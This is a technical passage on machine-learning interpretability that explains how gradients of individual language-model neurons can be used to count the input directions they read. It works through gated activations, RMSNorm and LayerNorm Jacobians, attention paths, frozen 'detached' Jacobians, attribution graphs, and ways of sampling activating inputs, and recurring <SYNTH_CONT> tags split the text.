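Researchers can also differentiate the pre-activation z instead of the activity. By the chain rule, the gradient of σ(z) in any input space is σ′(z) times the gradient of z, so at a given input the two are parallel unless one of them is zero. With respect to the normalized MLP input, the gradient of z is always w. The gradient of z becomes useful when taken with respect to an earlier layer, where it varies with the text but is not reversed or zeroed by σ′(z).

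For example, suppose an upstream ReLU unit with weight vector u₃ suppresses the river neuron so strongly that the neuron is off whenever the unit is on. The gradient of the activity is then zero on every text that activates the unit, so u₃ never appears in the sample, although it does appear in the gradient of z on those texts.

The gradient of the activity is the right one for measuring how much a small change would alter the neuron's output. Raising z from −9 to −8 has almost no effect on a GELU neuron's output, although the gradient of z is as large there as anywhere else. Pre-activation gradients can therefore include directions that hardly affect the output on real text.

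### The gradient of a gated neuron

Write h for the normalized input, g for the gate vector w_gate, and i for the linear input vector w_in. The neuron's activity is

f(h) = Swish(g · h) (i · h)

where Swish(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The first factor has the gradient Swish′(g · h) g and the second has the gradient i, so the product rule gives

∇f(h) = Swish′(g · h) (i · h) g + Swish(g · h) i

The coefficient of i depends only on the gate reading g · h, while the coefficient of g depends on both g · h and i · h. Suppose g and i are perpendicular unit vectors and g · h = 2. Then Swish(2) is about 1.76 and Swish′(2) is about 1.09. The table shows how the gradient changes as i · h varies.

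| i · h | Activity | Gradient | Angle from i |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −5.28 | −3.27g + 1.76i | −62° |
| −1 | −1.76 | −1.09g + 1.76i | −32° |
| 0 | 0 | 1.76i | 0° |
| 1 | 1.76 | 1.09g + 1.76i | 32° |
| 3 | 5.28 | 3.27g + 1.76i | 62° |

The first and last gradients have a cosine of −0.55, and the gradient rotates continuously through the 123 degrees between them. If most inputs had i · h near −3 or 3, a clustering method would find two groups. If the values were evenly spread, the gradients would form one continuous arc, which an algorithm such as k-means would split into however many clusters the user requested. Treating opposite vectors as the same does not help, since the lines through the first and last gradients still meet at 57 degrees.

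The rank is clear because any two rows of the table give gradients that are not parallel. If i · h has mean zero and variance one while g · h stays at 2, the eigenvalues of M are 3.10 and 1.19, both clearly above zero.

The gate reading can also be negative, which gives four combinations of signs.

| Gate reading g · h | Linear reading i · h | Activity | Coefficient of g | Coefficient of i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
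| positive | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| positive | negative | negative | negative | positive |
| between −1.28 and 0 | positive | negative | positive | negative |
| between −1.28 and 0 | negative | positive | negative | negative |

When the gate reading is below −1.28, Swish′ is negative, so the coefficient of g changes sign in the last two rows. Unlike with an ungated neuron, keeping only inputs with positive activity does not remove reversals. For example, when g · h = −0.5 and i · h = −3, the activity is 0.57 and the gradient is −0.78g − 0.19i, which has a cosine of −0.97 with the gradient in the last row of the first table.

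The same formula holds in an earlier layer if g and i are replaced by the gradients of the two pre-activations, which now vary with the text. Differentiating each pre-activation on its own gives two sets of gradients, so one can count the directions that open the gate separately from those that enter through the linear input.

### Gated neurons in trained models

A gated neuron reads a plane only if g and i point along different lines. The two vectors are nearly perpendicular in most neurons, but Gerstner and Schütze found many outliers in almost every layer. They also examined six neurons from the last layers of OLMo-7B, chosen because their outputs favor or suppress particular words. In five of the six, the cosine between g and i had an absolute value between 0.45 and 0.72. The double-checking neuron for "well" has a cosine of 0.48, so its two vectors meet at about 61 degrees.

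As the vectors get closer to lying on one line, the second dimension becomes harder to detect. If the two coefficients are uncorrelated and equally large on average, and g and i are unit vectors with cosine c, the eigenvalues of M are in the ratio 1 + c to 1 − c. This ratio is about 6 to 1 for a cosine of 0.72 and 199 to 1 for a cosine of 0.99. In the second case, a threshold might well discard the smaller eigenvalue as noise.

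The angle between a neuron's gate and linear input weights can change during training. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that the absolute cosine between them rose steadily during pretraining, and attributes this alignment to long training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. According to *TWEO* (2025), gate and linear input vectors that lie along the same line make extreme activations larger. The activity of such a neuron grows with the square of a single reading, so the neurons with the most extreme activations may be closest to having a single read direction. Most neurons' gate and linear weights could stay nearly perpendicular while the average cosine rises, but a count of such neurons at one point in training may not hold later.

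The angle between the gate and linear input vectors does not determine which sign combinations occur on real text. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that records how often each of the four combinations occurs and shows the texts with the strongest activations in each. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens. One neuron in its last layer, whose output relates to the word "again", has a cosine of about 0.72 between the two vectors in the tool's sign convention. The sign is a convention because reversing both the linear input and output vectors leaves a neuron's effect unchanged. The gate reading was positive and the linear reading negative on 67.7% of tokens, although the two readings would have the same sign 75% of the time if inputs came from all directions equally often.

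Both readings were negative on 17.34% of tokens, and only this combination was clearly connected to "again". It often occurred on "once", where "again" is a plausible next word. The neuron's activations on these tokens never exceeded 1.58, while its activations overall ranged from −5.12 to 3.48. A sample of the strongest activations would therefore miss the most interpretable group of inputs, along with the gradients in the last row of the sign table.

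Closed gates (those with a negative gate reading) are common in some layers. Oh and colleagues found that in the first quarter of OLMo-1B's layers, the share of neurons with a negative average gate value rose from 18% to 84% during training. Agreement between the weights and the average gradients fell from 80% to 17%. It fell because the coefficient of i in the formula is Swish(g · h), which is negative when the gate is closed. When Oh and colleagues left out contributions from closed gates, agreement was 90–92% in every gated model they tested.

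A closed gate multiplies the linear reading by a small number, never below −0.278, but these contributions add up over thousands of neurons. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, studied how an MLP counteracts what the previous layer added to the residual stream. In ten gated models, closed gates accounted for 71% to 140% of this effect. The share can exceed 100% because open gates can reinforce what the previous layer added. Discarding inputs that close a neuron's gate would therefore remove part of what the neuron does.

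The method determines how much these inputs influence a count for one neuron. M weights each gradient by its squared length, so a closed-gate gradient of −0.278i gets about one fortieth the weight of an open-gate gradient of 1.76i. If we scale all gradients to length one, the two get equal weight.

### Upstream units and the size of a linear region

In an earlier layer, the slopes of the upstream units also enter the gradient. When the river neuron is on, and without the direct path, its gradient with respect to s is

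σ′(u₁ · s) u₁ + σ′(u₂ · s) u₂

With ReLU units, this produces the three clusters found earlier. With GELU, each slope can take any value between about −0.13 and 1.13, so the clusters spread into a patch of the plane, but the rank is still two.

A smooth activation function rarely switches a path off completely. A GELU unit at z = −1 still contributes −0.08u₂, so, unlike with ReLU, u₂ can appear in the gradients even if no text in the sample turns the unit on. By z = −4, however, the slope is only −0.0005 and the contribution falls below any practical threshold. Nearly every upstream unit contributes to every gradient, so with thousands of units the exact rank can keep rising until it reaches the number of samples or the dimension of the space, and the rank is therefore informative only with a threshold.

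In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the gradient stays the same as long as no unit switches on or off, because the network is exactly linear over that region. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of local linearity in deep learning CT denoising networks*, measured the size of these linear regions in a network that removes noise from CT scans and has about 1.9 million ReLU units. They inserted an artificial 9 mm lesion into a lung scan, raised its contrast from 0 to 0.02 per millimeter in small steps, and recorded every switch. Contrast changes of around 10⁻⁸ per millimeter, about one two-millionth of the range, were enough to move the network into a new region.

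Counting each region as a separate cluster would give an enormous number of clusters, even though the Jacobians in different regions were very similar. To test how widely one Jacobian applied, Fan and colleagues computed it at one input and used it to predict the network's output at others. Wherever the average pixel error exceeded 5%, they added another Jacobian, starting where the error was largest. In each set of 900 combinations, they varied the lesion's contrast and one other property: its size, the background intensity or the length of spikes on its edge. Three or four Jacobians were enough for each set, and four were enough for 8,000 combinations of contrast, size and background intensity.

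A version of the network with GELU needed a similar number, but a transformer needed substantially more. The order was different when only the random noise in the scan changed. At the standard noise level, a single Jacobian gave an average error of 2.96% for the ReLU network, 0.74% for the GELU version and 0.44% for the transformer. How close a network is to linear can therefore depend on what changes in the input. Anatomy also affected the error. For a 6 mm lesion, using a Jacobian from a different part of the lung raised the ReLU network's error from 3.0% to between 3.7% and 5.9%.

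These experiments varied at most three features of small images. Texts usually differ in many more ways than lesions do, so a language model may need far more than four Jacobians. Fan and colleagues also judged similarity by errors in the output, and a 5% error doesn't correspond to any fixed angle between gradients. Their result still shows that a network can have far more activation patterns than noticeably different linear responses, and that the number of noticeably different responses depends on the error one accepts.

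### Larger steps, smoothing and path averages

When the exact gradient is too local, we can measure the neuron's response over a larger region, though this loses some detail. The simplest way is to take a finite step and divide the change in activity by the step's length. Dam and Gopalakrishnan used steps of 2% of the input's length to estimate how an MLP responds along a given direction. Each direction requires its own evaluation of the network, so estimating a full gradient in 4,096 dimensions takes thousands of evaluations instead of one backward pass.

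At z = −1, a GELU neuron has a slope of −0.08, but a step that raises z by 1 raises the activity by 0.16. Measuring only the larger step would miss that a small step lowers the activity. Finite steps can also reveal inactive units that the gradient misses. If an upstream ReLU unit has a weight vector of length one and a pre-activation of −0.3, its gradient is zero, but a step of 0.5 along the weight vector turns it on and gives an average slope of 0.4. However, larger steps are more likely to end at a vector that no text produces.

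Smoothing averages the gradients at many randomly perturbed copies of an input. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to every coordinate, the slope of a ReLU unit whose weight vector has length one becomes Φ(z/τ) instead of 0 or 1. For the neuron that adds two ReLUs, the exact gradient at an input where w₁ · x = 2 and w₂ · x = −0.5 is w₁. With τ = 1, the smoothed gradient is 0.98w₁ + 0.31w₂, which includes the second direction even though its unit is off. Smoothing preserves the subspace but turns the three clusters into a continuous range of mixtures.

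Noise that is moderate in each coordinate is large overall in a high-dimensional input. A normalized vector with 4,096 coordinates has a length of about 64, and noise with τ = 1 has about the same length, so the perturbed input would be half noise. With τ = 0.02, the noise has a length of only 1.3, but it reveals only units within about 0.04 of their threshold.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, often the zero vector, to the input. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) mentions that research on "knowledge neurons" uses it to score neurons. For a GELU neuron with no bias and a baseline of zero, the average slope along the line is GELU(z)/z, which equals Φ(z) and is always positive, so the reversal disappears. For the gated neuron with g · h = 2, the path averages at i · h = 3 and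 i · h = −3 are 1.47g + 0.78i and −1.47g + 0.78i. Their cosine is −0.56, almost the same as for the exact gradients. In these examples, path averaging removes the GELU neuron's false second direction and keeps the gated neuron's real one.

However, the result depends on the baseline, and the points along the line may not resemble any real input. Path averaging also weakens directions that matter only near the end of the line. If an upstream ReLU unit turns on only in the last tenth of the path, its slope averages 0.1 instead of 1. Its contribution to M then shrinks by a factor of 100, which makes a rare trigger even harder to find.

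## How layer normalization and attention change the gradient

The formulas in the previous section give the gradient with respect to the normalized vector that enters the MLP. Researchers often want the gradient with respect to the residual stream instead, because attention heads and earlier layers add their outputs there. Most current models normalize the residual stream before it enters the MLP, so even an ungated neuron's gradient with respect to the residual stream can change direction from text to text.

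### The derivative of normalization

Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm, which divides a vector x of d coordinates by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

h = γ ⊙ x / √(ε + mean(x²))

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, γ holds the gains, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If we ignore ε, the denominator is ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. A neuron with weight vector w and bias b then has the pre-activation

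z = w · h + b = √d (v · x)/‖x‖ + b

where v = γ ⊙ w is the weight vector with the gain folded in. The numerator v · x has gradient v. The length ‖x‖ has gradient x̂, which is x scaled to length one. The quotient rule gives

∇z = (√d/‖x‖) [v − (v · x̂) x̂]

The bracket is v with its component along the current input removed. In matrix form, the Jacobian of RMSNorm is (√d/‖x‖) diag(γ)(I − x̂x̂ᵀ), where diag(γ) is the diagonal matrix of gains. Multiplying x by any positive number leaves h unchanged, so a small step along x doesn't change z, and the gradient of z is perpendicular to x. As before, the gradient of the activity lies on the same line as the gradient of z.

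LayerNorm, the older version, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Multiplying by P = I − 11ᵀ/d does this, where 1 is the vector of ones. Write u for Px scaled to length one. Tomihari and Sato (2025), in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, derive the Jacobian without the gain. With the gain included, it is

(√d/‖Px‖) diag(γ) (I − uuᵀ) P

The gradient of z has the same form as before, with Px in place of x and v = P(γ ⊙ w). The gain and the mean removal are the same for every text, so they add no directions, and only the scale and the projection vary between texts.

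This assumes that normalization comes just before the MLP. In the older "post-norm" design, which RoBERTa uses, normalization follows each addition to the stream, so the MLP reads the stream directly. The projection then enters one step further back and multiplies every path, including the direct one, as Tomihari and Sato's formulas show.

### How far the gradient turns

Let c be the cosine between v and the input. The projection removes a component of v with length |c|‖v‖ and leaves one with length √(1 − c²)‖v‖, so the angle between the gradient and v is arcsin|c|, which is 17° for c = 0.3 and 37° for c = 0.6.

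Suppose v has length one and two perpendicular inputs both have cosine c with it. Apart from their scale, the gradients are v − c x̂₁ and v − c x̂₂. Their dot product is 1 − 2c² and each has squared length 1 − c², so the cosine between them is (1 − 2c²)/(1 − c²). For c = 0.3 this is 0.82/0.91, or 0.90. For c = 0.6 it is 0.28/0.64, or 0.44, so the gradients are 64° apart. Many clustering methods would find two directions for this neuron, although it has a single weight vector.

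Only a few inputs can be this unfavorable at once, because the squared cosines between mutually perpendicular inputs and v sum to at most 1. There can be at most 11 such inputs with c = 0.3, and only two with c = 0.6. In a larger sample, typical inputs are least similar when they share only their component along v. Two inputs then have cosine c² with each other, and their gradients have cosine 1 − c².

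| c | Turn away from v | Cosine of two gradients, perpendicular inputs | Cosine of two gradients, inputs that share only v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 37° | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 44° | 0.04 | 0.51 |

The river neuron from the first section is an extreme case. Its weight vector is (1, 1), and a river text gives the input (1, 0), so c is 0.71. If we put RMSNorm in front of the neuron, its gradient on a river text points along (0, 1), the direction for error messages. On an error message, it points along (1, 0). On a text with both, the input lies along the weight vector, so the gradient is zero. The example has only two coordinates, and the additional coordinates in a real stream would make c smaller.

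In the last column's case, the exact rank of the gradients equals the number of texts, because each text adds its own component. These components affect the gradient outer product matrix M less. With equal scales and many texts, v accounts for a share 1 − c² of the sum of M's eigenvalues, and the rest is spread thinly over the other directions. The stable rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, is then 1/(1 − c²). This gives 1.10 for c = 0.3 and 1.56 for c = 0.6, which round to one and two.

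The spread from the term −c x̂ is small in every direction only if the inputs differ in many ways. If the inputs fall into two topics, each with its own typical input, this term makes the gradients form two clusters as well. For a polysemantic neuron with one weight vector, the number of clusters would then reflect how many concepts the neuron responds to, even though it reads only one direction.

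The rank is high here because the pre-activation depends on ‖x‖, and therefore on every coordinate, not because of numerical error. In the multi-index model of the second section, r equals d. The rank correctly describes the neuron as a function of the raw stream, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how many weight vectors the neuron has.

The formula for z gives c = (z − b)/(√d ‖v‖). In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, with a v of length one and no bias, a pre-activation of 2 gives c = 0.03 and a turn of 1.8°, and c reaches 0.3 only when z is about 19. For a given neuron, the inputs with the highest pre-activations have the largest c. A sample of the strongest activations, which researchers usually collect, therefore contains the most distorted gradients.

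### Measurements on feature directions

Dunefsky and Cohan's method, observable propagation, starts from an "observable", a weighted sum of the model's output scores, such as the score for "she" minus the score for "he". It carries the observable backwards through chosen layers to find which direction in an earlier layer promotes it. The calculation is simpler without normalization, so they studied how much normalization rotates the resulting direction.

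Their theorem concerns a direction v drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, with d at least 8. The expected angle between v and the gradient through LayerNorm is less than

2 arccos √(1 − 1/(d − 1))

which equals 2 arcsin(1/√(d − 1)). One arcsine covers the removal of the component along the input and the other covers the removal of the mean. For the 2,048 dimensions of GPT-Neo-1.3B, the model they studied, the bound is 0.044 radians, or 2.5°. RMSNorm does not remove the mean, so its bound is about half that.

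They also compared directions computed with and without differentiating through LayerNorm. The cosine between the two versions was 0.9994 (2.1°) for a direction that separates C code from Python, 0.9990 (2.6°) for one that predicts a politician's party, and 0.9978 (3.8°) for the pronoun direction. They suggest that the pronoun direction changed most because its path runs through several LayerNorms.

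These results are reassuring for a typical direction, but they do not cover a neuron's strongest inputs. A random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/d with any given input, so c would be around 0.02 for GPT-Neo. Inputs selected for strongly activating a neuron have a much larger c. The measurements also cover only three directions in one model. One can compute c for any neuron and text instead of assuming that it is small.

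Normalization also changes the gradient's length. Dunefsky and Cohan point out that the length is roughly inversely proportional to ‖x‖, and the average ‖x‖ varied widely between the layers of GPT-Neo. A text with twice the ‖x‖ therefore counts about a quarter as much in M. Scaling the gradients to length one removes this difference but not the change in direction.

### Freezing the scale

The usual remedy is to treat the factor √d/‖x‖ as a constant during differentiation. The gradient then becomes (√d/‖x‖) v, which lies along v for every text, so an ungated neuron has rank one again. In PyTorch, this takes one call to `detach`, which stops gradients from flowing through a quantity without changing its value.

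Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proposed this for a different reason. They wanted the contributions of all input coordinates, computed as gradient times input, to add up to the output. With the ordinary gradient they cannot, because the gradient is perpendicular to x and its product with x therefore sums to zero. Ali and colleagues derive the exact relation for LayerNorm. The sum of the contributions before normalization is the sum after it multiplied by

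1 − Var(x)/(ε + Var(x))

If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, about 0.001% of the sum remains. When the scale is held constant, the contributions add up to √d (v · x)/‖x‖, which is the pre-activation minus the bias.

The river neuron is again an extreme case. Its gradient on the input (1, 0) points along (0, 1), so both entries of the contribution vector are zero, as they are for the other two inputs. Clustering contribution vectors taken before normalization therefore requires the frozen version.

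Freezing the normalization scale also discards the real effect of x on that scale. With v = (1, 0), x = (3, 4), and the factor √d and the bias left out, the neuron's reading is 3/5 = 0.6. The frozen gradient is (0.2, 0), and the true gradient is (0.128, −0.096). The table compares the change each gradient predicts with the actual change in the reading when one coordinate grows by 1.

| Change | Actual change in reading | True gradient predicts | Frozen gradient predicts |
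|---|---|---|---|
| first coordinate, 3 to 4 | +0.107 | +0.128 | +0.200 |
| second coordinate, 4 to 5 | −0.086 | −0.096 | 0 |

The neuron has no weight on the second coordinate, yet raising that coordinate lowers the reading because it makes the whole vector longer. In a language model, any component that lengthens the stream without adding to v · x weakens the neuron's reading in the same way. The frozen gradient is the right one for counting the vectors whose dot products enter the neuron, but predicting the effect of a small intervention on the stream requires the true gradient.

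A more drastic option is to replace the normalization. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) needed Jacobians between sets of learned features in a language model with 216,000 parameters. LayerNorm made the formula unwieldy because each output coordinate depends on all the input coordinates. They fine-tuned the model to use DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately. This removes the coupling, but the Jacobian still depends on the text because the slope of the squashing function varies with each coordinate's value. Replacing the normalization also produces a different model, whereas freezing it leaves every activation unchanged.

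### Freezing every nonlinear factor

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* extends the idea to a whole model. Normalization, gated activation functions and attention can each be written as A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. The method freezes A(x) at its current value in every layer, then differentiates the output with respect to the input embeddings. This gives a "detached Jacobian" with one matrix per input token, and the output is the sum of each matrix times its token's embedding. For Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the relative error of this sum was below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision, as expected if rounding is the only source of error.

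The detached Jacobian reproduces the output at a given input and the ordinary Jacobian does not, but the ordinary Jacobian more accurately predicts how the output changes when the input changes slightly. For example, t² can be written as t times t with the first factor frozen. At t = 3, the frozen slope is 3, and 3 × 3 gives the function's value, 9. The true slope is 6, and 6 × 3 gives 18. At t = 3.1, the function equals 9.61. The true slope predicts 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6, while the frozen slope predicts 9 + 3 × 0.1 = 9.3.

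If scaling the input by a factor s scales the output by sᵏ, the true Jacobian times the input equals k times the output. A transformer mixes three kinds of scaling. For a ReLU network without biases, k is 1, so the true Jacobian times the input equals the output. For normalization, k is 0, which is why the contributions vanished. For a product of two linear readings, k is 2.

Exact reconstruction is also a weak test, because many matrices pass it. For any function f and any nonzero input x, multiplying x by the matrix f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² gives exactly f(x). The detached Jacobian is also exact at x, but it is a better choice because it follows the model's own operations. Golden considers its failure at nearby inputs less important for language models, since real inputs are always token embeddings and not points between them. That argument holds at the embedding layer, but in the middle of a network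 the residual stream takes a different value for every context, and interventions move it to values that no text produces.

Golden computed a detached Jacobian from the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of other prompts, and mixed the result into a later layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. So some of the information in the matrix still applies in other contexts, but these were pilot results with one phrase on three models, and the experiment did not measure how well the matrix predicts any neuron's activity.

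The detached Jacobians were close to rank one. Golden measured this by the stable rank, here the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the first token's matrix averaged 1.01 for Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 for Llama 3.2 3B. The stable rank of the map from the embeddings to each successive layer fell steadily with depth. A stable rank of 1.06 still allows a second singular value about a quarter as large as the first.

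Each row of a detached Jacobian is the frozen gradient of one output coordinate, so a low rank means that many coordinates depend on the same few input directions on one text. These ranks do not measure how many directions a single neuron depends on across texts. Counting those directions requires the same row from many texts, because a model could have a rank-one matrix on every text while any given row points in a different direction on each.

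The choice of which factors to freeze can also determine in advance how many input directions the gradients reveal. The detached Jacobian freezes the Swish factor of a gated neuron, which removes the gate vector from every gradient taken at the MLP input. Relevance patching, a method from *RelP* (2025) for finding the components behind a behavior, keeps both vectors by sending half the gradient through each factor. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses relevance patching.

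### Gradients through attention

Gradients traced back beyond the current layer also pass through attention. Suppose one head that feeds the neuron gives source position i the weight p_i, where the weights sum to one. Let W be the head's linear map, and let a_i = v · (W x_i) be the reading the neuron would get if the head attended only to position i. With normalization frozen and its scale left out, the head contributes the weighted average ā = Σ_i p_i a_i.

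The weights come from scores. Position i has the score x_i · (K x_j), where x_j is the vector at the current position and K is a fixed matrix, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights. For a source position other than the current one, the derivative has two parts:

∂ā/∂x_i = p_i Wᵀv + p_i (a_i − ā) K x_j

The first part, the value path, is what the head copies. Its direction Wᵀv is the same for every text. The second part, the pattern path, is how a change at position i would shift attention towards or away from that position. Its direction K x_j depends on the current token and everything the model has added to it, so it can differ in every text. The rank of K is at most the size of the head, often 64 or 128, so one head can add at most that many dimensions in this way.

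Suppose two source positions have weights of 0.5 each and readings of 1 and −1. At the first position, both parts of the gradient have a coefficient of 0.5. If Wᵀv and K x_j are perpendicular and equally long, the gradient lies 45° away from the value direction. If the weights are instead 0.99 and 0.01, the coefficients at the first position become 0.99 and 0.02, and the angle shrinks to about 1°. But if attention moved to the other position, the head's contribution would change from 0.98 to −0.98. A head that attends almost entirely to one position therefore resembles a ReLU unit that is off, because the gradient does not show the large effect that a bigger change would have.

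Ali and colleagues show that the pattern path can add an error to gradient times input. When the scores and the inputs average zero under the attention weights, the contributions add up to the correct total plus twice a covariance between the scores and the inputs. The covariance appears twice because both the source positions and the current position influence the scores. This error can make some heads appear more or less important than they are. Ali and colleagues solve this by also freezing the attention weights, which leaves only the value path.

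Freezing the attention pattern removes its derivative from the gradient, but the pattern still differs between texts. With several heads, the frozen gradient at a source position is Σ_h p_h W_hᵀv, where p_h is the weight that head h gives to that position. Each head adds a fixed direction, and the text determines the weights. Suppose two heads have perpendicular directions of equal length. If their weights are 0.9 and 0.1 on one text and 0.1 and 0.9 on another, the cosine between the two gradients is 0.22. In a layer with 32 heads, the gradients from a single weight vector can span up to 32 dimensions.

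The number of paths grows quickly with depth, because in each layer a path can go through any of the heads or straight along the residual stream. With 32 heads per layer, two layers give up to 33² = 1,089 paths, each with its own fixed direction. Three layers give up to 35,937, more than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical stream. So the exact rank can reach the full dimension even if attention, normalization and every MLP in between are frozen.

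The frozen directions also do not show how much a head matters. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, Dunefsky and Cohan computed the direction that each head reads for the difference between "she" and "he", leaving out the attention weights. Two heads had vectors of length 237 and 236. When they replaced each head's output with its output on a contrasting prompt, the head with the vector of length 236 had the largest effect, 5.0 units of score, while the other was not among the top four. They suggest that this may be because their method leaves out the calculation of attention scores.

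Methods differ in whether they freeze attention. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which studies image transformers, freezes it to examine what the model copied, given where it attended. The paper contrasts this with AttnLRP, which also traces contributions through the softmax and the attention scores.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs rely on the same freezing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced them to show the steps by which a model produces its output on one prompt. The method first trains a substitute for the MLP layers, made of units called features that are easier to interpret than neurons. For each prompt, it then freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators and adds a correction for the substitute's errors. Each edge of the graph is an upstream feature's activation times the derivative of a downstream feature's pre-activation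 with respect to that activation. The derivative also stops at the MLP outputs, so it includes only paths through attention heads and along the residual stream. The incoming edges add up to the pre-activation, just as the frozen contributions did for a single neuron.

The method also works with ordinary neurons, with edge weights taken from the neuron's frozen gradient. These weights apply only to one prompt, because on another prompt the heads attend to different positions, and the edge between the same two features can have a different weight even though the model's parameters are the same.

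With the correction, the frozen version of the model exactly matches the original's activations and outputs on the chosen prompt. Ameisen and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee that the two use the same mechanisms. They therefore tested the graphs by changing features and checking whether the rest of the model responded as predicted. The responses generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

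One of their examples shows what freezing leaves out. An 18-layer model read "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph traced the letters back to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" had almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main role is to steer attention, which their graphs do not explain. A neuron can depend on an earlier word in the same way. The frozen gradient would then omit that word's effect on attention, however many texts the sample included.

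## Choosing the inputs and turning gradients into a count

The number of read directions we find for a neuron depends on which texts we sample and how we analyze the gradients. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) argues more generally that the concepts we read from neurons depend on the set of inputs and the rule for turning activations into a statement, so both need reporting.

### The procedure

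1. Choose the neuron and the input space. Decide whether to differentiate the activity or the pre-activation, and which factors to freeze.
2. Run the model on a large body of text and record the neuron's activity at every token. Set aside half of the documents for later tests, and draw a sample of activating inputs from the rest.
3. Run a backward pass from the neuron for each sampled input and store the gradient. In an earlier layer, attention gives each preceding token position a gradient of its own, so choose one position, usually the current token's.
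4. Drop gradients below a minimum length. Scale the others to length one, but keep a copy of the originals.
5. Stack the n gradients as the rows of a matrix G and compute its singular values. The square of each singular value, divided by n, is an eigenvalue of the gradient outer product matrix M.
6. Project the gradients onto the leading singular vectors and cluster them, treating a vector and its opposite as one direction.
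7. Repeat the analysis on the held-out documents and on a neuron known to have one direction.
8. Change the input along the directions found and check that the activity responds as expected.

For 3,000 gradients with 4,096 coordinates each, G takes up about 49 megabytes, so steps 5 and 6 need little compute. Most of the compute goes to running enough text to find the activating inputs. The texts in a batch do not affect one another, so we can sum the neuron's activity at one token per text and get the gradients for the whole batch from one backward pass.

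### Which activating inputs to sample

Researchers usually take the inputs with the strongest activations. They could also draw activating inputs at random, which represents each kind of input in proportion to its frequency, or split the activation scale into ranges and take the same number of inputs from each.

Suppose a neuron has a million activating inputs. Of these, 900,000 have an activity between 0 and 1, 90,000 between 1 and 2, 9,000 between 2 and 3, and 1,000 between 3 and 4. One read direction matters for only 1,000 of the million, all in the same activity range. The table shows how many of those 1,000 inputs we should expect in a sample of 1,000.

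| Range containing the 1,000 inputs | Strongest 1,000 | 250 from each range | 1,000 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 1,000 | 250 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

Sampling only the strongest activations finds a direction perfectly if that direction produces them, but fails completely otherwise. Sampling evenly across activation ranges does better than random sampling unless the direction's inputs fall in the lowest range, where they are mixed with 900,000 others. Combining even and random sampling covers both cases. For a gated neuron, the ranges should include negative activations, and it helps to sample each of the four sign combinations separately.

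Sampling evenly across activation ranges exaggerates how common strong activations are. To estimate M for ordinary text, we can weight each gradient by its range's share of all activating inputs divided by that range's share of the sample. Here the weights run from 3.6 for the lowest range to 0.004 for the highest. Weighting makes rare directions small again, so the unweighted sample is better for finding directions and the weighted one is better for judging how much they matter on average.

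There is some evidence that different activation ranges correspond to different concepts. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded activations on texts with known topics in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama models. For many of the neurons that respond most to a topic, the activations for each topic formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with limited overlap between topics. They then read science and technology news stories whose activations fell in different parts of one Llama neuron's distribution. Stories near the mean were about chips and processors. Stories near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as pricing plans for Wi-Fi, and one near the lower end was about genetically altered marathon runners.

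They also tested the ranges by intervention. In a GPT-2 model that sorts encyclopedia articles into 14 categories, they set to zero the half of one layer's neurons that were most active for a target category. Accuracy fell by 81 percentage points on that category and by 15 on the others. When they set the same neurons to zero only within the target category's range, the drops were 78 and 1.5 points. The separation was much weaker in Llama, where the other categories still lost 66 points, compared with 91 when the neurons were set to zero everywhere.

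Haider and colleagues use "neuron" for a coordinate of the hidden state that passes between layers, not for an MLP neuron. They also did not measure gradients. Their results are a good reason to sample inputs across the whole activity scale, but they don't show that each activity range has its own read direction, since one weight vector can produce responses to several concepts.

### The cost of rare directions

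If a direction activates the neuron on only 0.1% of activating inputs, a random sample of 1,000 activating inputs will miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A 95% chance of sampling it at least once requires about 3,000 inputs. A clustering method needs several examples, and a 95% chance of getting at least ten requires about 15,700 inputs.

Even when the sample includes the direction, the spectrum (the list of eigenvalues) barely changes. Suppose the scaled gradient is w₁ on 99.9% of inputs and a perpendicular vector w₂ on the rest. The eigenvalues of M are then 0.999 and 0.001. If the other eigenvalues are exactly zero, the second is easy to tell from rounding error. But in an earlier layer, normalization and attention produce many eigenvalues of that size.

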